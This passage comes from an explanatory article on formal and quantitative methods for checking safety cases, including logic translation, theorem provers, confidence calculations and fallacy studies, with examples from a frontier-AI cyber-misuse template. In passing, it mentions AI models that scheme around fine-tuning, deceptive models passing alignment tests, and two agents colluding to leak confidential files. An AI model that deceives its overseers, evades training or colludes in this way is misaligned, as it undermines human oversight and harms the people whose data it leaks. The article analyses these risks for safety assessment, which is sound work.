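| Completeness | A property that every object of one type should have | Every assessment must be finished |
| Correct use of theories | Whether the author filled in a reusable subargument properly | The case supplies the evidence that a standard argument about static analysis requires |
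| Compatible theories | Reusable subarguments that do not belong together | Testing rules for one level of software criticality with coverage rules for another |

In the ArduCopter case, the completeness check failed because the security assessment did not have the property "process complete". The solver traced the failure to that assessment, which could save a reviewer a long search. But the solver treats anything it cannot derive as absent, so the failure does not show whether the assessment was unfinished or the author had just forgotten a label. Murugesan and colleagues also tried the method on avionics and nuclear cases. They report positive feedback from users, but not how many errors the method found or missed.

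People still have to supply most of the meaning. The solver can detect that "no vulnerabilities" conflicts with "residual security risks" only because somebody wrote a rule saying so. The same limit applies to evidence. Murugesan and colleagues describe a teenager's father who has to decide whether a student called Tim is a safe driver. The argument includes the claim that Tim has never had an accident, but one testimonial mentions a minor accident missing from the official records. The father would notice the contradiction if he read the testimonial, but the solver would detect it only if somebody had recorded the accident as a label. Language models can suggest labels from the text, though Murugesan and colleagues describe this support as limited.

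### Translating a step into logic

Other researchers translate the content of the claims more fully. Bandur and McDermid (2015), in *Informing Assurance Case Review Through a Formal Interpretation of GSN Core Logic*, formalised part of GSN to find out what must be true for an argument to be consistent. They then turned these conditions into questions for people who review arguments in ordinary language, so reviewers do not have to write any formulas. If the answer to any question is no, the reviewer cannot assume that the argument is free of contradictions. This matters in a deductive argument because contradictory premises imply every conclusion, including that the system is safe.

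The top step of the cyber-misuse argument shows what a fuller translation can reveal. Let *a* stand for any kind of attack, and let risk(*a*) mean that the AI system makes the risk from that attack unacceptable. The symbol ¬ means "not". For every *a*:

- Assumption A1: risk(*a*) ⇒ conventional(*a*) or novel(*a*)
- Goal G2: conventional(*a*) ⇒ ¬uplift(*a*)
- Goal G3: novel(*a*) ⇒ ¬risk(*a*)
- Goal G1, the conclusion: ¬risk(*a*)

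A theorem prover could not derive G1 from the other three lines. They leave room for a conventional attack that involves no uplift but still has an unacceptable risk, because G2 is about uplift and G1 is about risk. The proof needs another premise:

- W: conventional(*a*) and ¬uplift(*a*) ⇒ ¬risk(*a*)

This premise appears nowhere in the diagram, and it is doubtful. It could be false for a system that lets unskilled attackers hit many more targets with their usual methods, because the template does not count that as uplift. A reader of the GSN diagram can easily miss the gap because "no uplift" sounds like "no added risk".

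The translation also contains a choice that no prover would flag. In the diagram, G1 is about the total risk from deploying the system, but the formula covers each kind of attack separately. Ten kinds of attack could each pose an acceptable risk but together pose an unacceptable one. Bloomfield and Rushby anticipate this problem when they say that an argument split over hazards needs a side-claim that it covers them both individually and in combination.

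### A safety case for a theorem prover

A complete argument needs many such steps. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, translated Holloway's example of a control system with three hazards so that a theorem prover called PVS could check it. In slightly simplified notation, the main step is

appropriate(claim, system, context) and, for every h in allhazards(claim, system, context), handles(system, h) ⇒ safe(claim, system, context).

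PVS has no built-in understanding of "safe", "handles" or "allhazards". It knows only what the other premises state about them. One of those premises links the list of hazards to a document:

good_doc(hazard_doc) ⇒ allhazards(claim, system, context) = {H1, H2, H3}.

Here good_doc(hazard_doc) means that the reviewers have read the hazard analysis and agree that it establishes these three hazards and no others. They record their agreement by adding good_doc(hazard_doc) as a premise, without which the proof cannot be completed. Other documents are treated the same way. For example, hazard H2 could be catastrophic, so its probability must be no more than one in a million per year, and the reviewers have to accept a fault tree analysis that supports this figure.

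PVS checked a fuller version of the argument in seconds. It also listed every premise it used, including each document the reviewers had to approve. For an auditor, this list may be more useful than the proof, because it shows which human judgements the conclusion depends on. Rushby suggests using separate versions of good_doc for developers and reviewers so that the auditor can see who approved what, though PVS cannot check whether anyone read the documents carefully.

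Rushby's formulas have no notion of time, which matters for systems that must respond before something bad happens. Brunel and Cazin (2012), in *Formal Verification of a Safety Argumentation and Application to a Complex UAV System*, used *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "until". They applied it to a drone, and wanted software to check the argument automatically. Graydon quotes their formula for the claim that the drone's "detect and avoid" function is correct. With d for the distance to an obstacle and m for the minimum safe distance, it is

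G (d < m) → ((d ≠ 0) U (d > m)),

where G means "always" and U means "until". The intended meaning is presumably that whenever an obstacle is too close, the drone gets clear of it without hitting it.

By the usual conventions, however, G applies only to the first bracket. The formula then means that *if* the obstacle is too close at every moment, the drone will at some moment be clear of it. That consequence contradicts the condition, so the formula is true whenever the obstacle is not always too close. A drone that starts at a safe distance and then flies into a tree would satisfy it. Another pair of brackets fixes the problem:

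G ((d < m) → ((d ≠ 0) U (d > m))).

This may just be a slip in the notation, but software would check whatever formula it was given, so someone who understands both temporal logic and drones has to confirm that the formula matches the claim. Brunel and Cazin note that a safety argument ultimately has to convince a certification authority, not a specialist in temporal logic.

### Where the doubt goes

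Graydon objects that making a safety argument deductive only moves the doubt into a premise. This objection applies to Rushby's translation, where the premise is that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards. If the engineers overlooked a fourth, PVS would still complete the proof, but the system might be unsafe.

Rushby accepts that identifying hazards depends on human judgement, and designed the translation so that the function "allhazards" marks where that judgement enters the argument. Rushby rejected the alternative of starting with a set of all potential hazards and letting the logic pick out the real ones, because it would suggest that such a set exists independently of the people looking for hazards.

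Defenders of deductive steps reply that the doubt was already there, and that a precise premise makes it easier to examine. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if subclaims only "strongly suggest" a parent claim, either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing. Once someone writes down the missing claim, reviewers can attach a defeater to it, ask for a separate argument in its favour, or list it as an assumption. The cyber example supports this reply, because anyone who sees premise W can think of attacks that refute it, whereas the original arrow contains nothing so specific to dispute.

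Graydon's survey includes a method from security engineering that puts the reply into practice. Haley and colleagues divide an argument into a formal outer part, which proves that a system meets a security requirement if certain premises are true, and an informal inner part, which supports those premises. In one example, the proof relies on the premise that anyone with human-resources credentials works in that department. The inner argument supports this premise with the claim that trustworthy administrators hand out the credentials in person. It also includes the possible objection that a member of the department might be dishonest.

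However, finding the doubt does not reduce it. Bloomfield and Rushby would support the claim that all hazards have been identified with evidence that the engineers diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, but the step from that evidence to the claim is still inductive. Their approach also assumes that developers understand almost completely how their system works. They had in mind systems such as flight controls and nuclear plants, and discuss AI separately. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so its developers would have a much weaker basis for claiming to have found every hazard.

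Reviewers also cannot judge each premise entirely on its own. Rushby thinks it is a benefit that reviewers could concentrate on one item at a time once a prover has checked the logic. Graydon disagrees, and gives the example of a program's measured running time. The measurement may be accurate, but only if nothing interrupts the program. A reviewer has to see how the argument uses the figure to know whether that matters.

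Insisting on deduction can also tempt authors to write premises that are too strong. "We have identified every hazard" makes the step deductive, but for a new AI system it is probably false, which would make the argument unsound. The author could instead claim that any hazards the team missed would add little to the total risk, and the step to a top claim about total risk would still be deductive. Reviewers could then look for evidence about that premise, such as how serious the hazards missed by earlier searches were.

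## Numerical confidence in safety-case diagrams

A logical check of a safety case treats a claim as supported whether reviewers are 99% or only 80% sure of it. Some researchers therefore give each piece of evidence a number and use these numbers to calculate how much to believe the claim at the top.

### What the number means

**Confidence** in a claim is usually a subjective probability, an assessor's degree of belief that the claim is true. The claim may also state a probability, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, an assessor might be 80% confident in the claim "This model causes a serious cyberattack in less than one year in a thousand." Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call the probability in the claim internal and the assessor's confidence external. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier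 AI safety cases*, compare external confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If 19 of every 20 days forecast as sunny turn out sunny, listeners can be 95% confident in the forecaster's next prediction of sun.

Being 90% confident that a system has no dangerous faults does not mean expecting it to fail in 10% of uses. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, connect the two figures with the formula

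P(failure in one use) = P(failure in one use, if the system is faulty) × (1 − confidence that it has no faults).

If a faulty system would fail once in 100 uses, and we are 90% confident that the system has no dangerous faults, the estimated probability of failure per use is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The formula is useful only if there is a good chance that the system has no dangerous faults, which would be hard to argue for a large language model.

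Verbal expressions of confidence can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby note that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also mention the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about its seals in cold weather.

### Multiplying confidence and adding doubt

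Suppose a claim rests on two subclaims, A and B, and an assessor is 90% confident in each. If the claim needs both, the rules of probability give

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

If claims A and B are independent and we have 0.9 confidence in each, the **product rule** gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 confidence that both are true. The independence assumption can easily be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an operating system that has to keep tasks apart both in time and in memory. These are separate claims, but a single fault in the kernel could make both false.

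The **sum-of-doubts rule** avoids the assumption. Doubt is 1 minus confidence, and doubt about the parent claim is at most the sum of the doubts about its subclaims. Here that sum is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so confidence is at least 0.80. Confidence is 0.80 if A and B are never false together and rises to at most 0.90, when they are always false together. These limits are known as **Fréchet bounds**, and narrowing them requires information about how A and B are related.

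With either rule, confidence falls quickly as an argument grows. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's calculations, each claim rests on four others, and the assessor is 99% confident in each input at the bottom. By the product rule, confidence is 96% one level up, then 85%, then 52%, and only 7% at the fourth level, where the claim depends on 256 inputs.

Barrett and colleagues met this problem when they applied both rules to the cyber-misuse template. They expanded one part of it into the claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. This rests on three subclaims:

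- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day;
- the developer updates the safety case within five days of detection;
- the system goes offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

Each subclaim has one item of evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. Another side-claim is that the three steps follow each other without delay, for a total of seven components. Barrett and colleagues assumed probabilities for illustration. Using these, the product rule gave the seven-day claim a confidence of about 20%, and the sum of doubts gave it a confidence of zero.

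Barrett and colleagues then calculated how confident an assessor would need to be in each of the seven components to reach 95% overall. If p is the confidence in each, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95 and the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95. Both give about 99.3%. They thought this would be very hard to achieve, particularly for claims about the future, and the complete safety case would have many more components.

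### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to make the numbers at the bottom of the argument less dependent on one person's opinion. In this method, experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

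Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better *calibrated* than the website's forecasters, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But good calibration does not require much knowledge. If 30% of such questions resolve to "yes", a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

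They then used the panel to estimate the probability of eight objections to the cyber template. It gave 67% to the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a system down, and 19% to the one that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the estimates for each objection had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points. The method is therefore reproducible, but copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts.

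The objections are also worded too vaguely for anyone to check their probabilities, unlike Metaculus questions, which have definite answers. For example, the panel gave 71% to "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", but that objection doesn't specify which risks, by how much or by when.

### Four ways for subclaims to combine

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use. They objected that the results are always low and hardly depend on the shape of the argument. If a developer adds a second, independent reason to believe a claim, both rules reduce confidence in it, because the new reason counts as one more thing that could be false.

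Their replacement starts from the situations in which the parent claim would be false, which they call concerns. The assessor asks how the subclaims divide the work of ruling these out. The table lists the answers they consider, and its last column gives their results for three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
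| **Diverse:** each checks the whole parent claim by a different method | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |
| **Contained:** one rules out everything that the others do | Take the highest confidence | 0.90 |
| **Partitioned:** each covers a separate part, such as one hazard | Average them, weighted by each part's share of the risk (here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) | 0.865 |
| **Cumulative:** each step relies on the earlier ones | Multiply, using confidence in each step given that the earlier ones succeeded (here 0.90, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.761 |

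For comparison, the old product rule gives 0.612 and the sum of doubts gives 0.55. The same three starting figures can therefore give almost any answer from about even odds to near certainty, depending on how the subclaims are related. An ordinary GSN or CAE diagram could have the same arrows in every case, so the assessor has to learn how the subclaims are related from the text or the author.

In the diverse case, the parent claim can be more certain than any of its subclaims. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a program contains unreachable code, such as old debugging instructions that should never run. The assessor is 95% confident that testing has ruled this out and 90% confident that static analysis, which examines the code without running it, has too. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the assessor can be 99.5% confident that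 the program contains no unreachable code.

This calculation does not match the logic of the argument, because Assurance 2.0 still requires both subclaims to be true before the parent counts as supported, while 99.5% is the probability that at least one of them is true. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the difference and say that logic and probability have different purposes, so an assessor should first establish that the argument is sound and only then ask how strongly to believe it.

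The contained case is useful mainly as a cautious limit. If at least one of two subclaims has to be true, the Fréchet bounds for confidence in the parent are

max(a, b) ≤ confidence ≤ min(1, a + b),

where a and b are the confidences in the subclaims. For two subclaims at 49%, the diverse rule gives 74%, but the true figure could be anything from 49% to 98%. An assessor who doubts that two methods are independent can use the lower limit instead.

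### Barrett's result under the new method

Barrett and colleagues' seven-day claim is an example of the cumulative case. The developer cannot respond to an attack that nobody has detected, and the subclaims about updating the safety case and removing the system already assume that the earlier steps have happened. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, multiplying is therefore correct here. Confidence of 48% in detection, 81% in revision and 56% in removal still gives a result of about 22%. The new method does not improve this result, and each component still needs confidence of roughly 99.3%.

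However, 22% is the probability that the developer meets all three deadlines, while the parent claim is only that the whole process takes no more than seven days. If detection took two days and revision took three, the developer would miss the first deadline but could still finish within seven days. Confidence in the parent claim should therefore be at least 22%, and perhaps much higher. A better argument would estimate how long the whole process takes and include in the claim the probability that it takes no more than seven days.

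The new method makes it harder to extend Barrett and colleagues' pessimism to a whole safety case. They themselves noted that diverse arguments might do better, and suggested monitoring both criminals' online chats and reports shared between companies' security teams. If each source gave 48% confidence in detection and the two failed independently, confidence in detection would rise to 1 − 0.52² = 73%, and confidence in meeting all three deadlines would rise from 22% to 33%. But an attacker who stayed quiet and left few traces might evade both, so the real gain could be much smaller.

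### Bayesian networks

For subclaims with more complicated connections, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, with a table of probabilities for each variable.

Their example is a program that developers test with an *oracle*, a procedure that decides whether each test result is correct. The developers derive both the program and the oracle from the same specification. Bloomfield and Rushby made up these probabilities:

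| | Specification correct (99%) | Specification wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | 99% | 50% |
| Oracle is correct | 95% | 2% |

Overall, the program has a 1.49% probability of being wrong, and the oracle has a 5.93% probability. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong about 0.09% of the time. In the network, the probability is 0.54%, six times as high, because a wrong specification tends to make both wrong. Tests are least likely to reveal the problem in these cases. The same thing could happen in an AI evaluation if the developer used one badly written policy both to train the model and to instruct the automated grader.

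Software cannot produce such a Bayesian network from a safety-case diagram alone, since the diagram does not show that the program and the oracle share a source of error. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes one attempt, a method by Denney, Pai and Habli whose network roughly copies the structure of the safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby object that such a network is complicated to use but omits the dependencies between subclaims, which were the reason for using one. They suggest using Bayesian networks only for the steps that need them.

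### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. An assessor might give a claim 50% because the evidence is evenly balanced, or because there is none. **Subjective logic** separates these cases by replacing the probability with an *opinion*, which consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three always add up to 1. If r observations support a claim and s count against it, the usual formulas are

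belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The opinion is (0, 0, 1) with no observations and (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) with 49 observations on each side. An opinion also includes a base rate, the probability the assessor would use without any evidence. With a base rate of 0.5, both opinions correspond to a probability of 50%.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic to give every link in a GSN diagram a numerical meaning.

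| In the diagram | In subjective logic |
|---|---|
| A link from a goal to its support | Deduction, which needs one opinion about the goal if the support holds and another if it fails |
| Subgoals that must all be true | Multiplication, the equivalent of "and" |
| Alternatives, any one of which is enough | Co-multiplication, the equivalent of "or" |
| Several sources of support for one claim | Fusion, with different versions for independent and dependent sources |
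| An assumption attached to a goal | A condition on the goal, which the assessor can keep or remove by deduction |

This settles whether a goal needs all of its subgoals, which the GSN standard leaves open. The author still has to say which operation each strategy stands for.

In Herd and colleagues' example, the top goal, G1, depends on both G2 and G3. G2 is the claim that a hazard has been mitigated, and two independent sources, G4 and G5, support it. G3 has two alternatives, G6 and G7. Items of evidence support G4, G6 and G7, but G5 has none. Every link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, to allow for doubt about the reasoning.

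Suppose the assessor believes all the evidence completely. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. G4, G6 and G7 each rest on their evidence through one link, so each has a belief of 0.95.
2. G5 is completely uncertain. Fusing it with G4 leaves G4's belief unchanged, and the link to G2 then reduces it to 0.91.
3. Either G6 or G7 is enough for G3, so the pair together are almost certain. The link to G3 brings belief down to 0.95.
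4. After G2 and G3 are combined and passed through the last link, G1 has a belief of 0.86, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.14.

Even with perfect evidence, the top goal is well short of certain, and all the remaining uncertainty comes from the links. In a second scenario with weaker evidence, the opinion about G1 is (0.74, 0.05, 0.21). An auditor could use such figures to see whether better evidence or better reasoning would help more.

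The example also shows two problems that may not be visible in the top number. First, G5 has no support at all, yet this doesn't lower confidence in G1, because fusion treats an empty source as absent. The gap would have been serious if G2 had needed both G4 and G5. Second, Herd and colleagues assume that a goal is certainly false if its support is false, and describe this as conservative. This assumption commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent, so "disbelief" in the top goal may mean only that an argument for it has failed.

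*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) also raises the concern that a number does not show how strong the knowledge behind it is, and proposes doing without numbers. It marks a claim true or false only if the knowledge about it is strong, and uncertain otherwise. If the justification for a reasoning step is not marked true, the conclusion is uncertain regardless of the values of its subclaims.

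They apply this to a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. In tests, the tool found cracks as well as experts looking at the same photographs. But the claim to be shown was that it does as well as experts who inspect the structure in person, and they might notice more than they would in a photograph. Nobody in the example knows whether they would, so the top claim is uncertain. Assigning a probability of, say, 85% could have made this gap look like a small loss of confidence.

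Effort is another obstacle to quantitative methods. Herd and colleagues' method needs two opinions for every link, so a large safety case would need hundreds. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lets assessors describe their confidence in words, which software represents as fuzzy sets with gradual boundaries. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how the effort grows with the size of the argument. On average, Certus took less effort than Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory, an older theory related to subjective logic, but its worst case was the most complex of the three.

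### Counterexamples from NASA

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and one used weighted averages. The methods' inventors had mostly supported them with a single example in which the answer looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense.

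In one group of counterexamples, a single very weak subclaim barely lowers the average because the many others are strong. Suppose a safety claim needs 20 hazards to be under control, and an assessor is 95% confident about 19 of them and 5% confident about the other. The average is 90.5%, although one hazard is almost certainly not under control.

In another counterexample, the average depends on how the author divides the argument. Two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author replaces the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%.

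The third example uses a Bayesian network for an argument that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, the network gives 89.5% confidence in safety. The argument should fail if confidence in the list's completeness drops to 0.01%, but the network still gives 86.4% confidence in safety.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor should calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound. Reviewers would not accept a subclaim with 5% confidence as true, so they would never reach the calculation. For the list of hazards, their method multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90%, the result is 76.5% for the original list and 0.009% for the nearly worthless one.

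They call the example of the ten smaller subclaims contrived, because an author would normally divide an argument along natural lines. A better answer is that if the original subclaim accounted for half the risk, its ten replacements should share that half, which keeps the weighted average at 72.5%. The problem arises only if the assessor gives all eleven subclaims equal weight.

The reply about weak subclaims is less complete. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in 19 of 20 equally weighted subclaims, and accept the other as true with only 60% confidence. The average is still about 93%, so an assessor would have to look at the individual figures to find the weak subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the product and sum-of-doubts rules as an additional check, since both are highly sensitive to a weak subclaim.

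Their new method can also give an odd result. In the example of the unreachable code, the assessor is 90% confident in the side-claim that testing and static analysis are diverse enough. Multiplying 99.5% by 90% gives 89.5%. But the assessor was already 95% confident from testing alone, and extra supporting evidence should not lower that confidence. The multiplication treats a failure of diversity as if it made both methods worthless, when it would only mean that the second method added less. The Fréchet lower limit would be a better fallback, since it never falls below 95%.

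Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses them to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby report no such study, and avoiding known counterexamples is not a substitute for one. Many safety engineers remain unconvinced. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

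### Evidence from a shared source

All these calculations depend on knowing how the pieces of evidence are related. Herd and colleagues note that the assumption of independence often fails in safety arguments, for example when several metrics rely on the same dataset or AI model.

If two subclaims at 90% tend to be wrong together, the product rule understates confidence in a claim that needs both. It gives 81%, but the true figure could be as high as 90%. The rule for diverse subclaims overstates confidence in the same situation, giving 99% when the true figure could be as low as 90%. A developer who switches from the product rule to the diverse rule therefore replaces a cautious error with an optimistic one.

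Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

If two metrics come from one dataset, a good result on the first may make a good result on the second almost certain, whether or not the claim is true. Both probabilities on the right are then close to 1, so the second metric adds almost no evidence for the claim.

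Suppose two metrics each suggest that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, and an assessor has 5% doubt about each. Treating them as diverse gives 99.75% confidence. But suppose most of the doubt comes from a shared 4% chance that the test questions are too unlike real attacks to show anything. No other metric calculated from the same questions can remove that 4%, so the two metrics give only about 96% confidence. Ten such metrics would still give about 96%, whereas the diverse rule would put the remaining doubt at about one in ten trillion. Adding one test with new questions, 5% doubt and no flaw in common with the first set would raise confidence to 99.8%.

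## Which errors formal checking finds

Translating a safety argument into logic takes time, and fewer people can read the result. The translation is worthwhile only if authors make mistakes that software can detect and reviewers would otherwise miss.

### Twenty proposals and little evidence

In 2015, Graydon surveyed proposals for formalising safety and security arguments to see what evidence supported them. Graydon searched four digital libraries for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument". One search returned 40,283 results, so Graydon looked at only the first sixty results of any long list. Graydon narrowed the results to 72 papers by title and abstract, then to 20 by reading the papers in full.

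Six of the 20 papers claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but none gave substantial evidence for this. Only one tried to show that authors often make mistakes these checks could catch.

Graydon selected and classified the papers alone, and a second researcher might have chosen differently. A single good experiment that the search missed would weaken the conclusion. However, Rushby, who wrote some of the surveyed papers, had already pointed out the lack of experiments. Theorem provers had found subtle flaws in Rushby's own proofs about software, which suggested that they might do the same for safety cases. But Rushby still described testing whether formalisation helps as one of the most important tasks for the future.

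### Fallacies in three real safety cases

The paper that tried to show a need for checking cited *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), in which Greenwell, Knight and colleagues reviewed three real safety cases. One was for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, another for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and the third was a preliminary study for a safety case covering all European airspace. Two reviewers read each argument separately, then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies, finding 45 in total.

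| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | The premises do not bear on the claim | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | A word or phrase is ambiguous | 10 |
| Red herring | Irrelevant material distracts the reader | 5 |
| Omission of key evidence | The argument lacks something it needs | 5 |
| Hasty inductive generalisation | The author generalises from too few cases | 4 |
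| Drawing the wrong conclusion | The evidence supports some other conclusion | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | The author assumes that a whole is safe because its parts are | 2 |

The total overstates the number of separate mistakes, because 15 of the 16 cases of wrong reasons repeated the same inference. Counting that inference once leaves 31 mistakes.

Graydon points out that none of the seven kinds is strictly a **formal fallacy**, an error that would still be visible if someone replaced the argument's terms with meaningless symbols. One formal fallacy is affirming the consequent: "If a model is aligned, it passes this test. This model passed. So it is aligned." A proof checker would reject this argument. The 45 mistakes were **informal fallacies**, which depend on what the words mean or on facts about the world.

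This is weak evidence about safety cases in general. Greenwell and colleagues chose three of the eight public safety arguments they had found, partly because people without expert knowledge could follow them, and two of the three were preliminary. The reviewers did not translate the arguments into logic, so they could have missed formal errors in ordinary sentences. Greenwell and colleagues later left formal fallacies out of a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers to look out for. They considered formal ones unlikely because software can check a purely deductive argument, but that is a reason to expect few of them only if someone runs the check.

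The review does show that people need some help. Both reviewers flagged the same mistake in only 8 of the 45 cases. Some of the disagreement arose only because one reviewer stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. But in the aircraft separation case, each reviewer flagged two ambiguous passages, and they flagged different ones.

### Why a proof checker passes these mistakes

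The study of European airspace committed the fallacy of composition. It argued that the whole airspace is safe because each region is, but did not consider what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. In logic, the step might be

safe(region₁) and … and safe(regionₙ) ⇒ safe(airspace).

An author might enter the rule that an airspace is safe if each of its regions is safe, along with evidence about each region. A proof checker will then correctly derive that the airspace is safe, even though it has no information about aircraft crossing between regions. An AI developer could make the same mistake with two agents, one that can read confidential files but has no internet access, and another that can use the internet but cannot open the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but they can do it together if they can exchange messages.

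In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues propose a way for software to catch some informal fallacies, though only those that somebody has anticipated. When an argument goes from the safety of the parts to the safety of the whole, the software would look for an explicit premise that the parts do not interact. It could have flagged the airspace argument, but the author could have cleared the flag by adding the premise, even if it was false. The software would detect appeals to the wrong authority by looking up each authority's field in a database, which someone would have to build.

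A proof checker would also accept the wrong reasons in the aircraft separation case. One claim was that enough evidence showed the design of the flight crews' training to be valid. It had four supporting premises, but three of them were only that the planners had specified some aspect of the training. An author could turn this into the rule "if these aspects are specified, the design is valid", and the checker would apply it without reporting an error.

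A reviewer who saw that rule written out would probably object to it, but careful authors can write such rules in plain English too.

### The bank by the river

Graydon illustrates another informal fallacy, equivocation, with a short program in the logic programming language Prolog:

- is_a(desert_bank, bank). *Desert Bank is a bank.*
- adjacent(bank, river). *Banks are next to rivers.*
- adjacent(X, Y) :- is_a(X, Z), adjacent(Z, Y). *If X is a kind of Z, and Z is next to Y, then X is next to Y.*

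A Prolog program derives the conclusion that Desert Bank, a financial institution, is next to a river. The program contains no logical error, and each premise is true on its own, but "bank" has two different meanings across the premises.

The word "aligned" could cause the same problem in a safety case for an AI model:

- aligned(model_7). *Model 7 is aligned, since it passed the company's alignment tests.*
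- honest_when_unobserved(X) :- aligned(X). *An aligned model shares its overseers' goals, so it does not deceive them when nobody is watching.*

The program concludes that Model 7 is honest when unobserved. But in the first line "aligned" means that a model passed certain tests, and in the second it means that a model has certain goals. This mistake is harder to spot than the one about the bank, because researchers use the word in both ways, and a model that passes the tests may well share its overseers' goals.

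The repair is to replace "aligned" with two terms, "passed_tests" and "shares_goals". The program then can't reach its conclusion unless the author adds a rule that any model that passes the tests shares its overseers' goals. That rule is doubtful, because a deceptive model might also pass. Formal checking reveals this missing premise only after a person has noticed the double meaning and separated the terms.

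### Graydon's five experiments

Because so little evidence existed, Graydon proposed five experiments to measure the benefits and costs of formalisation.

| What to find out | How |
|---|---|
| Whether software saves reviewers work or catches errors they miss | One group looks only for informal fallacies and another looks for both kinds. Compare their times and count the formal fallacies that the second group misses. |
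| How much effort formalisation takes | Time volunteers as they translate an argument, allowing for their experience with logic. |
| Who can still read the argument | Give people from different professions a formal or an informal version, and test their speed and understanding. |
| Whether formal templates prevent mistakes | Compare people who fill in and review an ordinary template with people whose software checks each entry. |
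| Whether formalisation makes it harder to judge if evidence is good enough | Compare how long assessors take and how far they agree. |

The last experiment concerns a disagreement about how assessors should work. To judge whether a test report is good enough, an assessor has to know what depends on it. In GSN or CAE, the assessor can follow the arrows upwards. Rushby suggested removing the corresponding premise and rerunning the proof checker to see what fails. Graydon objects that this does not help when errors are a matter of degree. For example, an estimate of a program's running time can be slightly or badly wrong, but the assessor can only keep or remove the premise that states it.

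No published study appears to have carried out any of the five experiments as Graydon described them. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) comes closest to the fourth, but it uses a language model to fill in the templates, so it does not show how often people make mistakes with them or whether checking the entries would help. The first experiment would be fairly cheap, and it would be the most useful because nobody knows how many formal fallacies a human reviewer misses.

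### How well people judge formal statements

There also seems to be no controlled experiment that gives people the same safety argument in GSN, CAE and prose and tests how well they understand it. Several studies report practitioners' opinions of the notations, but people can find a diagram clear and still misread it. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 17 of the 19 people interviewed had used a structured notation such as GSN. Many of them liked how it organised information, but four were critical, including one who thought that details of syntax and semantics distracted people from the argument. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), practitioners' average importance rating was 3.86 for having a clear structure that helps people communicate a safety argument and 3.14 for having diagrams that are easy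 to understand.

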